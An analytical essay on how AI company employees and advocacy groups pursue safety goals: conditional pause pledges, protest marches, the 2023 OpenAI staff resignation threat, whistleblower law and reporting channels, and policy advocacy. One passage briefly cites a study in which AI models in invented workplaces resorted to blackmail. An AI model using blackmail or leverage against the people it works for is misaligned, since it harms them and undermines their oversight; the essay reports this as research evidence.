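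Judging by the July statement, the threshold would be very hard to reach. Signing the statement was a much smaller commitment than stopping work, yet Mowshowitz noticed that no xAI staff had signed. A condition requiring even one signature from every company would therefore have failed. Leaving out the companies that are hardest to recruit from would make the condition easier to meet, but those companies could then catch up during the pause. Requiring only a few people from each company might also be achievable, but a company that lost 2% of its staff for three months would barely slow down unless those people were exceptionally important.

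A commenter on an earlier LessWrong post, *Stop pushing the bus*, argued that strikers normally return to work when their employer grants a demand, but an employer has nothing to offer researchers who object to capabilities work itself. The 2026 proposal partly avoids this problem by setting an end date and seeking a response from governments. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* says that employees who oppose a pause may leave to do the same work elsewhere, which is a good reason for a pause to include every company.

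### Conditional marches and pledge platforms

Organisers have also tried conditional pledges for protests, where people usually give up a day or two rather than a career. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is asking people to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the website for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says MIRI will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge to attend. It explains that a large march can be powerful but a small one can send the wrong message.

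The page had 711 pledges when its designer promoted it on LessWrong in *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*. The designer hoped to pass 1,000 because people might then start to believe the march could happen, and the total might snowball. At the end of May 2026, the page had 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. In August, MIRI was still asking visitors to its website to pledge.

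One commenter wanted to start with a march of 10,000 people, citing protests in Moscow in 2011 that grew after the first rally showed that attending was safe. The designer at first thought 10,000 marchers would achieve almost nothing. The designer then conceded that smaller protests could build up to a large one, but thought this would take much more work and expected people to tire of repeated requests.

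The pledge has no deadline, so it can't clearly fail, and nobody learns that they are free to do something else. The march also has no date, and another commenter found it hard to promise to attend on an unknown day, even with the planned month's notice. If the total ever reached 100,000, some signers would have pledged years earlier, and many might not come.

Spartacus, a general website for conditional pledges, aimed to reduce the courage that early participants need "from heroic to average". Its plans included identity checks, adjustable anonymity and optional financial stakes to encourage people to keep their promises. An announcement archived in *spartacus.app* described successful trials with unions and AI safety organisations, but also an urgent search for a programmer after the main developer left unexpectedly. There is no known public campaign by AI company staff on the platform.

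### Asking chief executives for a conditional promise

Other protesters have asked chief executives to make the conditional pledge. The group Stop the AI Race marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco on 21 March 2026. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people to ask whether each company would stop developing new frontier models if every other major developer credibly did the same. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported that dozens gathered. Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at a second march on 11 July.

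This demand closely resembles the version of Tabarrok's contract that requires everyone to take part. Each company would stop only if all the others did, so none could free ride, and a company that made the promise would lose nothing if a rival refused. If companies can verify one another's compliance, a chief executive who prefers a universal pause to a race therefore has little reason to withhold the promise, though one who expects to win the race may have a reason.

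The novelist Robin Sloan joined the July march because of how its demand was worded. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired the wording's "elegance" and said he would not have attended a general protest against AI. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argued that such hedged demands can attract only a limited number of people. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers at a February march in London with a simpler demand, that chief executives publicly support a pause. The simpler demand may explain why turnout was larger than in July, but so could the different city and organisers.

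Some executives have come close to making the promise. According to Stop The AI Race, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, but none of the replies Berkowitz quoted specified what a company would do once its rivals agreed to slow down. Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so a promise that depended on every developer worldwide might never take effect.

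After that, the protesters turned to governments. Trazzi organised a march on 17 September to ask San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to enforce a pause in the city. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen protesters. A speaker from the group addressed a rally outside OpenAI on 20 October, part of a 50-city walkout calling on Congress to act. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) again put the San Francisco crowd at about two dozen.

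### The staff threat that reversed OpenAI's board

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a collective threat to resign can be. On Friday the 17th, the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as the board's chair and resigned the same day. Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed for Altman's return, but on Sunday night the board chose a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Within hours, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

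On Monday, employees published a letter saying they might resign and join Microsoft unless the entire board stepped down and Altman and Brockman came back. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees signed at first, and the total soon rose to about 700. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed although he had voted to dismiss Altman as a board member, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By late Tuesday, the two sides had agreed on Altman's return and a new initial board. The staff got most of what they had asked for, but Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, kept his seat.

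The threat was credible mainly because the signers had so little to lose by leaving. They wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. This assurance worked like Tabarrok's bonus but was more reassuring, because an employee could count on a new job however many colleagues signed. Some signers later told reporters that they had not wanted to work at Microsoft and had felt pressure to sign, so it is unclear how many would actually have left. Testing the threat would still have been an enormous risk for the board, since losing even half the staff would have crippled the company.

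Signing the letter also protected employees' wealth. Investors had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares worth far less. By contrast, a researcher who resigns over safety usually has to give up unvested shares, and a commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* doubted that a large fraction of employees would do that. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* describes an OpenAI rule that departing employees would lose even the shares they already owned unless they signed a restrictive agreement within 60 days, which included a promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the policy in 2024 after it became public.

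The demand was also clear, and everyone could see whether the board had met it. The letter came out three days after the dismissal, while Altman's future was still undecided and almost everyone at the company was following the dispute. The board had no time to negotiate with employees separately and little to offer them.

The staff used this power against the board responsible for OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefited humanity, even at investors' expense, and the legal authority to replace the chief executive. In practice, they could not use that authority when nearly all the staff and the company's largest investor opposed them. The dispute may not have been about safety. A law firm's 2024 review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, and the board had explained so little that employees could hardly judge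 its reasons. But if a future board ordered a costly pause, employees with valuable shares could make the same threat to overturn it.

### Why coalitions break, and the case for a few key people

An employer with more time can divide a coalition. Suppose ten engineers threaten to resign unless their company drops a contract worth $60 million to it, and the company can manage without seven of them. It needs to persuade only three to stay, so it could offer them $5 million each and spend $15 million to keep the contract. Once three have accepted, resigning would no longer stop the contract, so most of the others would probably stay without extra pay.

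An engineer who suspects that three colleagues will accept would rather be one of the three, so the company might be able to offer far less than $5 million. It could also offer a promotion, a transfer to a safety team, or help with a visa. A group whose members want slightly different things is easier to split, because the company can satisfy some of them with a partial concession.

A coalition can protect itself by keeping its members' names secret until it makes its demand, so the employer doesn't know whom to approach. It can also recruit more people than it needs, ask members to stake money, or set a deadline only days away. It has to act before its members leave one by one. Fortune (2026) noted that several researchers had publicly resigned from AI companies over the past few years. Such departures can draw attention to a problem, as Coxon's did, but a company can usually replace people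 who leave one at a time.

Some organisers therefore prefer to approach a few people whom the company can't easily replace. A Google DeepMind researcher opposing a military contract in 2026 thought Google would rather lose 100 research engineers than ten stars, and tried to win over its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Ten people can meet privately and agree on one demand. If the company could cope with losing nine of them but not all ten, the threat works only if everyone joins, so nobody can leave the job to the others.

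The same feature makes a small coalition fragile. If ten people each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their promise, the chance that all ten will do so is only about 60%. A coalition of 100 that needs only 80 would almost certainly survive the same rate of defection. But an employer that chooses whom to approach could still break it by persuading 21 people to stay.

Highly valued researchers would also lose more in shares by leaving, and their employer has more reason to pay them to stay. Their departure may help to stop a particular contract, but it won't slow AI development much, because a competitor will probably hire them. Many can apply pressure without leaving, because executives already listen to them. A Google DeepMind worker involved in the union campaign told Nolan (2026) that staff leverage had never been very direct, and had come from pointing out problems and making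 controversial projects more trouble than they were worth.

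## Reporting channels and organisations that take over an issue

Employees who object to a project have other work to do, and most return to it after a few months. An organisation can keep pursuing the issue because it pays someone to do so and keeps records. If a manager promises a review in March and the engineer who asked for it leaves in June, a compliance officer who wrote down the date can still ask what happened to the review.

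Reporting channels, inside or outside the company, usually take over problems that only insiders can see, while advocacy groups take over demands that are already public.

### What the "Right to Warn" signers wanted

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a few weeks after OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements came to light. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

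1. A company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by taking away money they have already earned.
2. It will set up an anonymous process through which current and former staff can take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

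*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) quotes the signers' complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", even though many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

OpenAI (2026) says it opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, two months before the letter. But its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle the reports, and the signers also wanted a way to report to outsiders. The fourth principle is the hardest for an employer to accept, because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed. OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

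### Whistleblower law in California, Europe and Washington

LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that California already protected employees who report a breach of any law. Bullock and Arnold describe a case that this protection might not cover. A company's tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. The company may not have broken any law, so an employee fired for telling a government agency might have no legal remedy.

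California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has not broken a law. However, it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing such risks. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly and set a lower bar for what they could disclose. Staff whom SB 53 does not cover may still have some protection, because it also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A developer that fails to do so breaks the law, and the older statute protects anyone who reports it.

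A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 that protection has extended to people who report breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025 the EU launched a secure online tool for reporting breaches of the Act. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers whistleblower protection, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter.

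US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers to the public, or security holes that could let someone steal a model. Employers could not enforce contract terms that waive those rights. Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it is still pending when the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

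Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups, or reports of highly speculative future harms. The limit on speculative harms matters because many people in AI safety communities worry most about systems that nobody has built yet. An employee who believes that next year's model could escape human control will struggle to show a specific danger today.

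### Reports that wait for a second witness

Even with legal protection, people are often reluctant to be the first to complain. In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a way around this. Someone who has been harassed, for instance, could leave a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who would forward it only if another person complained about the same harasser. The nonprofit Callisto later built such a system for reporting sexual assault on American campuses.

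A reporting escrow, like an assurance contract, takes effect only when enough people come forward. But it also keeps a report hidden until others match it, so a person whose colleagues stay silent reveals nothing.

Suppose five employees have seen a company misreport a safety test, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it openly. The chance that at least one does so is about 23%. If an escrow makes each of them 30% likely to file a report, the chance that at least two file, which is enough for a match, is about 47%. With only two witnesses, the chance of a match is 9%, slightly lower than the chance of an open report (about 10%). Escrows therefore suit problems that several people have seen. They also delay action on an urgent problem if the second witness is slow to report.

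Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, offers something similar. A worker puts an account of the problem and any evidence into an encrypted "digital safe". They can ask for help immediately or leave the material there until colleagues raise related concerns. Psst can then combine the accounts so that no one has to come forward alone. Matching these accounts is harder than matching harassment reports that name the same person. One employee may write that managers changed a test result and another that they rushed a launch, and somebody has to recognise that both accounts concern the same model.

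An escrow offers little protection to someone in a very small team. If only three people saw a result, a manager can guess who reported it, however good the encryption is. Anthropic staff have acknowledged the same difficulty with their company's anonymous channel. There appear to be no public figures on how many reports from AI companies Psst has matched.

### Whether insiders use and trust the channels

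The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in 2024, has interviewed current and former staff and contractors of frontier AI companies. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the text of a public appeal, reports that many did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken whistleblowing training. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing nonprofit may be more distrustful than their colleagues.

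No major AI company regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. A low number could mean that little is wrong or that nobody dares to report. The share of reporters who choose to stay anonymous would be a better indicator of trust.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies found that companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Reporting may catch problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules.

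Retaliation is the main risk. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards for tips about financial misconduct. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. If internal reporting carried no extra risk, about 75% of retaliation cases would still involve people who had tried it first. The higher figure suggests some extra risk, though the two percentages describe different groups of people. One likely reason is that an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

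The law can disadvantage people who, out of loyalty, report a problem only to their employer. In *Digital Realty*, the US Supreme Court held that the main financial whistleblower statute doesn't protect them from retaliation unless they also report to the SEC. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who have to act in the company's interest.

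### The campaign for published policies

On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign urging AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) names the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Transparency International and the National Whistleblower Center among the campaign's more than 30 backers. The Whistleblowing International Network announced that it had also joined (WIN, 2025).

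The campaign asked companies to publish at least their whistleblowing policies, including who can report, who investigates, how quickly, and what protection whistleblowers have. Ideally, companies would also publish results, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation, and whistleblowers' satisfaction with the process. AIWI argued that this would have almost no downside for the companies, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets.

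One company nevertheless sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that the group had prepared for this kind of reaction and was comfortable with its legal position. An employee who started the same campaign alone would have had less reason to be confident.

By January 2026, two of the six companies that AIWI tracks had published something about how to raise concerns. OpenAI was the first, with a three-page policy in October 2024, which it replaced with a 13-page version in January 2026. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The new policy made AI safety a separate category of concern, gave the compliance team a central role and promised to acknowledge reports within two business days. It did not explain how a whistleblower could appeal, or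 how independent the compliance team was from executives.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president, who is the chief executive's sister. Anthropic also promised to monitor whether the policy works, which AIWI said no other frontier company had done publicly.

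In January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. A month earlier, it had also listed Mistral. Other assessments of Google and Meta are more favourable. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, praised Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. Google may have told the institute more than it told the public. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Meta 8 for accessibility, compared with 2 for Google and 10 for OpenAI.

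The same analysis suggests that whether a company publishes its policy is a poor guide to the policy's quality. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, although only OpenAI had published its full policy at the time. AIWI had thought it unlikely that unpublished systems were stronger than OpenAI's. A company with a good policy can also still act badly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said that the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

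### How much the campaign achieved

Each publication has at least one explanation besides the campaign.

| Publication | What else was happening |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | A public scandal over its exit agreements; AIWI's campaign had not begun |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | SB 53 was about to take effect, and the Future of Life Institute was also asking about policies |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | SB 53 had just taken effect, and OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI sent its comments |

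AIWI described Anthropic as the first company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from a scandal or regulators. The claim about scandal seems fair, but California's governor had signed SB 53 in September, and the law took effect two weeks after Anthropic published. Anthropic says it had supported the law and that it issued a separate framework for complying with it in the same month it published the policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic had also told the institute in a survey that it planned to share more about the policy.

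But the law can't be the whole explanation. It requires companies to give staff an anonymous channel and tell them their rights, but it doesn't require them to publish the policy. Google also had to comply and did not publish a full policy. OpenAI's new policy also doesn't seem to have been written only to satisfy SB 53. It included improvements that AIWI had recommended, but AIWI noticed that it lacked explicit commitments to several things the law requires, including monthly updates to the whistleblower and quarterly reports to directors.

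The campaign addressed all six companies and four did not publish, so it was not enough by itself. It probably had the most influence on companies that were already rewriting their policies and deciding whether to publish them and what to include. AIWI's continued attention may prove more useful than the launch. AIWI compared OpenAI's two versions clause by clause, and next year it can ask Anthropic for the monitoring results.

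### Building a constituency

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of advanced AI, tries to influence politicians instead of companies. Its leaders argue that expert briefings can convince a member of the European Parliament that AI could be catastrophic without getting them to act, because industry is lobbying hard and no voters are asking for action. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, told a PauseAI conference in February 2026 that she agreed with the group but needed more public support. PauseAI wants to build that support by organising voters whom politicians can see and count.

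By mid-2026 it had spent less than $600,000 in about three years, less than Effective Ventures' legal bill after FTX collapsed. It had national groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month. Twelve of the groups had run a joint campaign that sent thousands of emails to politicians in 14 countries. The German group had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and the French group had over 100 paying members and its own staff.

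These numbers are impressive for the money, but they measure activity. The nearest thing to a policy result was a suggestion by Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, that the EU's code of practice might eventually include conditional limits on development. PauseAI also argues that politicians notice constituents who make an effort to write, yet its software lets people send a personalised email in under a minute. Politicians who know this may discount the emails, much as they can discount signatures on a mild open letter.

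ControlAI, another nonprofit, briefs legislators and asks them to sign a public statement about the risk from superintelligent AI. Its staff had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025, and by December more than 100 supported its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In Canada, a single employee, Samuel Buteau, formed a cross-party group of MPs who signed the statement. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 LessWrong post by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, reports that parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

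A legislator who signs has gone further than one who only listens, and a hearing puts the subject on the record, but neither a signature nor a hearing binds a government. The Canadian case still supports Marwell and Oliver's view that a few unusually committed people can do what a large group of moderate supporters does not, provided that someone pays them to do it full-time.

### Too many researchers for each advocate?

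Several advocates believe that funders pay for too little of this work. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that was running out of money, counted the full-time equivalent of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates in American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. CeSIA's head gives the same ratio, probably from the same count. The Center's head based the count on job titles from websites and LinkedIn, and kept the list of names private. After adjusting for researchers who also brief officials, the Center's head estimated about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, or almost three to one.

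The case for changing the ratio of researchers to advocates is that policy research helps mainly by giving advocates better proposals, so another researcher adds little when there are few advocates. Similarly, a surveyor makes a crew of 1,000 builders more productive, but it would be absurd for one person in a crew of two to survey full-time. Both authors also think the field already has good proposals that nobody has put into practice. CeSIA's head would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many.

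The analogy assumes that research works only through advocates, which isn't always true. In every presentation to policymakers, CeSIA's head uses a study in which AI models in invented workplaces resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail. It persuades people better than earlier demonstrations did, but researchers had to produce it first. A headcount can't show whether the next grant should fund another such study or another lobbyist.

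Both authors have a stake in the answer. The Center for AI Policy had failed to get money from most of the field's large funders, and CeSIA's head tells readers to discount the argument for this kind of work because CeSIA does it.

### When repetition is redundant

CeSIA's head also complains that funders consider it wasteful to support a second group with the same message. Repeating a known result earns little credit in research, but hearing the same warning from several independent people may be what makes an official take it seriously. The post cites experiments in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known methods of persuasion, shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, as evidence that one half-hour meeting with a busy official will achieve almost nothing. Industry has far more opportunities to repeat its message. Of 97 senior European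 Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

If a minister acts only after hearing from three separate groups, a funder who evaluates each group alone will see no result from the first two and may close both before the third arrives. Marwell and Oliver describe this kind of case, in which early contributions achieve little. It justifies funding groups that seem to duplicate each other's work.

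The evidence for repeated meetings is limited. Findings from doorstep conversations with voters may not apply to ministers, and nobody knows whether five meetings have five times the effect of one. According to the post, most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If so, an advocate with time for one more meeting may do better to visit someone new than to return to the same office.

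Repeating a concern also works only if the people raising it are independent of one another. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy's money was supporting AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, and presented the arrangement as a network gaining influence over Washington. An official who learns that three groups share a funder may count them as one.

### Credibility and polarisation

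Funders are also cautious because clumsy advocacy can make a subject partisan or lead to a bad law that is hard to repeal, whereas a useless paper only wastes money. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy saw no consensus on how best to respond to AI, or even on whether to speed it up or slow it down. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. Dean Ball, who later signed "Pacing the Frontier", also feared that governments in a hurry would lock in the wrong rules. CeSIA's head replies that AI policy is already partisan and that the disagreement with Ball is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance near 50% will accept a clumsy law that someone who puts it near 1% would reject.

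Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has argued that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can make things worse, as when people worried about AI founded new companies to build it. His argument applies more to vague warnings than to a group that asks legislators for a particular bill.

Credibility is harder to protect. CeSIA gets into some diplomatic meetings because officials see it as a serious technical organisation, and its head accepts that a pure advocacy group could get only so far there. One answer is for some groups to protest and others to advise, but this works only if officials can tell them apart. PauseAI refuses to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence, and tries to avoid looking hostile to technology in general, because either could damage the credibility of everyone who warns about AI.

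### How an organisation can drift from its supporters

Organisations also have interests of their own. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that officials end up controlling even democratic movements, because they know more than the members, run the communications and want to keep their jobs. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an exception, an American printers' union in which two organised parties had competed for office for decades, so members could vote out their leaders.

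PauseAI has recently become more centralised. A small executive team has replaced a leadership group of about 20 people, and senior volunteers now contribute through an advisory council. National groups operate under a brand licence that the centre can revoke, and they refer important press requests to the centre. These rules stop a local group from changing the message or endorsing violence, but they also give volunteers less power to correct the centre if it drifts. Paying members, such as those in France, can at least withhold their fees by leaving.

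Dependence on a few donors can have the opposite effect on an organisation. PauseAI said in mid-2026 that its money would run out in October. One forum user asked whether PauseAI had told the volunteers who were building local groups on the assumption that it would survive.

The need for access can also change what a group is willing to say. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional. Its head now thinks this was a mistake. Later, about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no specific risk because the groups feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

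AIWI faced a similar choice over whether to name the company that had sent it the cease-and-desist letter. Koch declined to because he was still trying to work with the company privately. That may have been the best way to get a policy published, but the company's employees were among the people AIWI exists to help, and they had good reason to want to know that their employer had sent the letter.

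## What a persistent advocate does, and the risks

Groups such as AIWI and ControlAI can pay someone to pursue an issue for years. Most demands within AI safety communities have no such backing, so anyone who pursues them usually does so alongside another job.

### The work between a complaint and a decision

Suppose one of the 200 employees who want their company to publish its safety test results decides to make it happen. She first finds out who can approve it. The chief executive could, but so could the head of policy, who has fewer competing demands. She then turns "we should be more open about testing" into a proposal the head of policy can accept or refuse. Under her proposal, the company would publish its results within 30 days of releasing a model, and the security team could remove details that would help an attacker.

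Next she drafts the policy, two pages that the head of policy could approve without further work. She looks for allies whose opinion will count, above all someone from the security team, whose objection could end the discussion. When a lawyer worries that publishing a bad result will invite lawsuits, she finds out how other companies handle that risk. After two weeks without a reply, she asks again.

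A petition with 200 names would help the advocate by proving that she isn't alone. But if the head of policy asks whether 60 days would do instead of 30, nobody can answer for the signers without consulting them. The advocate can agree on the spot, although her colleagues didn't choose her and some may think 60 days is too long.

Asking again is the easiest of these jobs and the one a crowd is most likely to neglect. Each reminder takes five minutes, but somebody has to remember when it is due. Moderate supporters face a small volunteer's dilemma each time, since each of them can leave the reminder to someone else.

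### Champions, issue sellers and policy entrepreneurs

Management researchers call a persistent advocate a champion. Donald Schon popularised the idea in a 1963 *Harvard Business Review* article about radical military inventions. He thought organisations resisted these inventions so strongly that a new idea "either finds a champion or dies".

In 1990, Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins compared 25 champions of new technology with 25 matched colleagues who had not championed it. The champions took more risks, tried to influence people more often and used a wider variety of tactics. The comparison can't show whether their projects would have failed without them. A champion can also get a poor project through a company. Stephen Markham and Lynda Aiman-Smith reported in 2001 that products with champions were about as likely to fail in the market as to succeed.

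Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford used the term "issue selling" for attempts by people below the top of an organisation to get its leaders to notice a problem. In 2001, they and two colleagues analysed 82 accounts of successful and failed attempts by managers at an American hospital. The managers believed that success depended on how they presented an issue, whom they involved and when they raised it. Some tied their issue to a goal the leaders already had. An employee who wants safety tests published could do the same by proposing this while the company prepares to comply with a new disclosure law. The findings rest on the managers' own explanations, and people can be wrong about why a boss agreed with them.

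Kingdon's research on policy entrepreneurs in Washington gives some idea of how often one person matters. He judged entrepreneurs to be very or somewhat important in 15 of his 23 case studies and unimportant in three. Successful ones had expertise, an official position or some other claim to be heard, as well as good connections or negotiating skill. They were also persistent, which he thought was probably the most important quality.

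Studying only successful changes can easily lead people to overrate advocates. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposals have a determined advocate, and 5% succeed whether or not they have one. A researcher who studied only the 50 successes would find an advocate behind 45 of them and might conclude that advocates were almost essential. The same caution applies to AIWI's collection of cases in which technology workers spoke up. All six named whistleblowers saw some change at their company, but AIWI published only 22 of the more than 70 cases it had reviewed.

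The political scientist Michael Mintrom avoided part of this problem in a 1997 study of school choice, the policy of letting parents choose among schools. He compared American states between 1987 and 1992, including states where nobody had taken up the cause. Legislatures were more likely both to consider school choice and to adopt it where a policy entrepreneur was at work. The study probably overstates the entrepreneurs' effect, because some may have been drawn to states where they already had a good chance, but it is still better evidence than a collection of success stories.

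### Minorities in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested whether a few people who never waver can change what others say. In 1969, Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux put four women who didn't know the experiment's purpose in a room with two actors posing as participants. The group saw 36 blue slides of varying brightness, and each person named the colour aloud.

| What the actors did | How often the real participants said "green" |
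|---|---|
| Said "green" every time | 8.4% |
| Said "green" on 24 of the 36 slides | 1.25% |
| No actors present | 0.25% |

About a third of the women in the first condition said "green" at least once. Consistency therefore mattered a great deal, although more than 90% of answers were still "blue".

Two actors made up a third of each group. When Moscovici and Lage tried a lone actor in 1976, the other participants said "green" only about 1% of the time, compared with about 10% when two actors agreed. A lone advocate may look eccentric, so recruiting a second person who says the same thing could be their most useful early step.

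The experiment shows little about how organisations decide. Participants lost nothing by calling a slide green, whereas an executive who gives up a contract loses money and has to explain why. The participants also had no manager to please, and the session was short.

Damon Centola and colleagues studied a larger minority in 2018. They divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people up and showed each pair the same photograph of a face. Each person typed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one. The confederates failed to change the convention when they were less than about a quarter of the group, but when they reached a quarter, most of the other participants switched.

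In this experiment, nobody cared which name won, and switching became profitable once enough others had switched. The result therefore doesn't prove that 25% of a population can change anything, though journalists and campaigners sometimes cite it as proof. A company's leaders may lose by changing course, however many staff want it. Reaching 25% would also take 1,000 people in a company of 4,000, and fewer than 10% of Anthropic's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier". The result is more relevant to customs among equals, such as whether researchers have a lawyer read an exit agreement before signing it.

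### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained the agreement that departing OpenAI staff had to sign or risk losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. In a passage Willison quotes, she reported in May 2024 that it banned them for life from criticizing the company or even admitting the agreement existed. Those who signed and later broke it could also lose their shares.

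Under the secrecy clause, former employees who hated the terms could not say so to one another without breaking the agreement, so nobody could find out how many others objected. Someone who refused to sign would be free to talk about the terms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, refused to give up his ability to criticise the company when he left in April 2024, though he was not yet sure what he would say. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and AIWI reports that this was 85% of his family's net worth. When asked about his decision on LessWrong, he said he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He was also still bound by confidentiality duties from when he was hired.

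Piper's first article appeared on 17 May. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Sam Altman's response that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. The following Wednesday, Piper published a second article based on leaked company documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed some of them, which cast doubt on his account.

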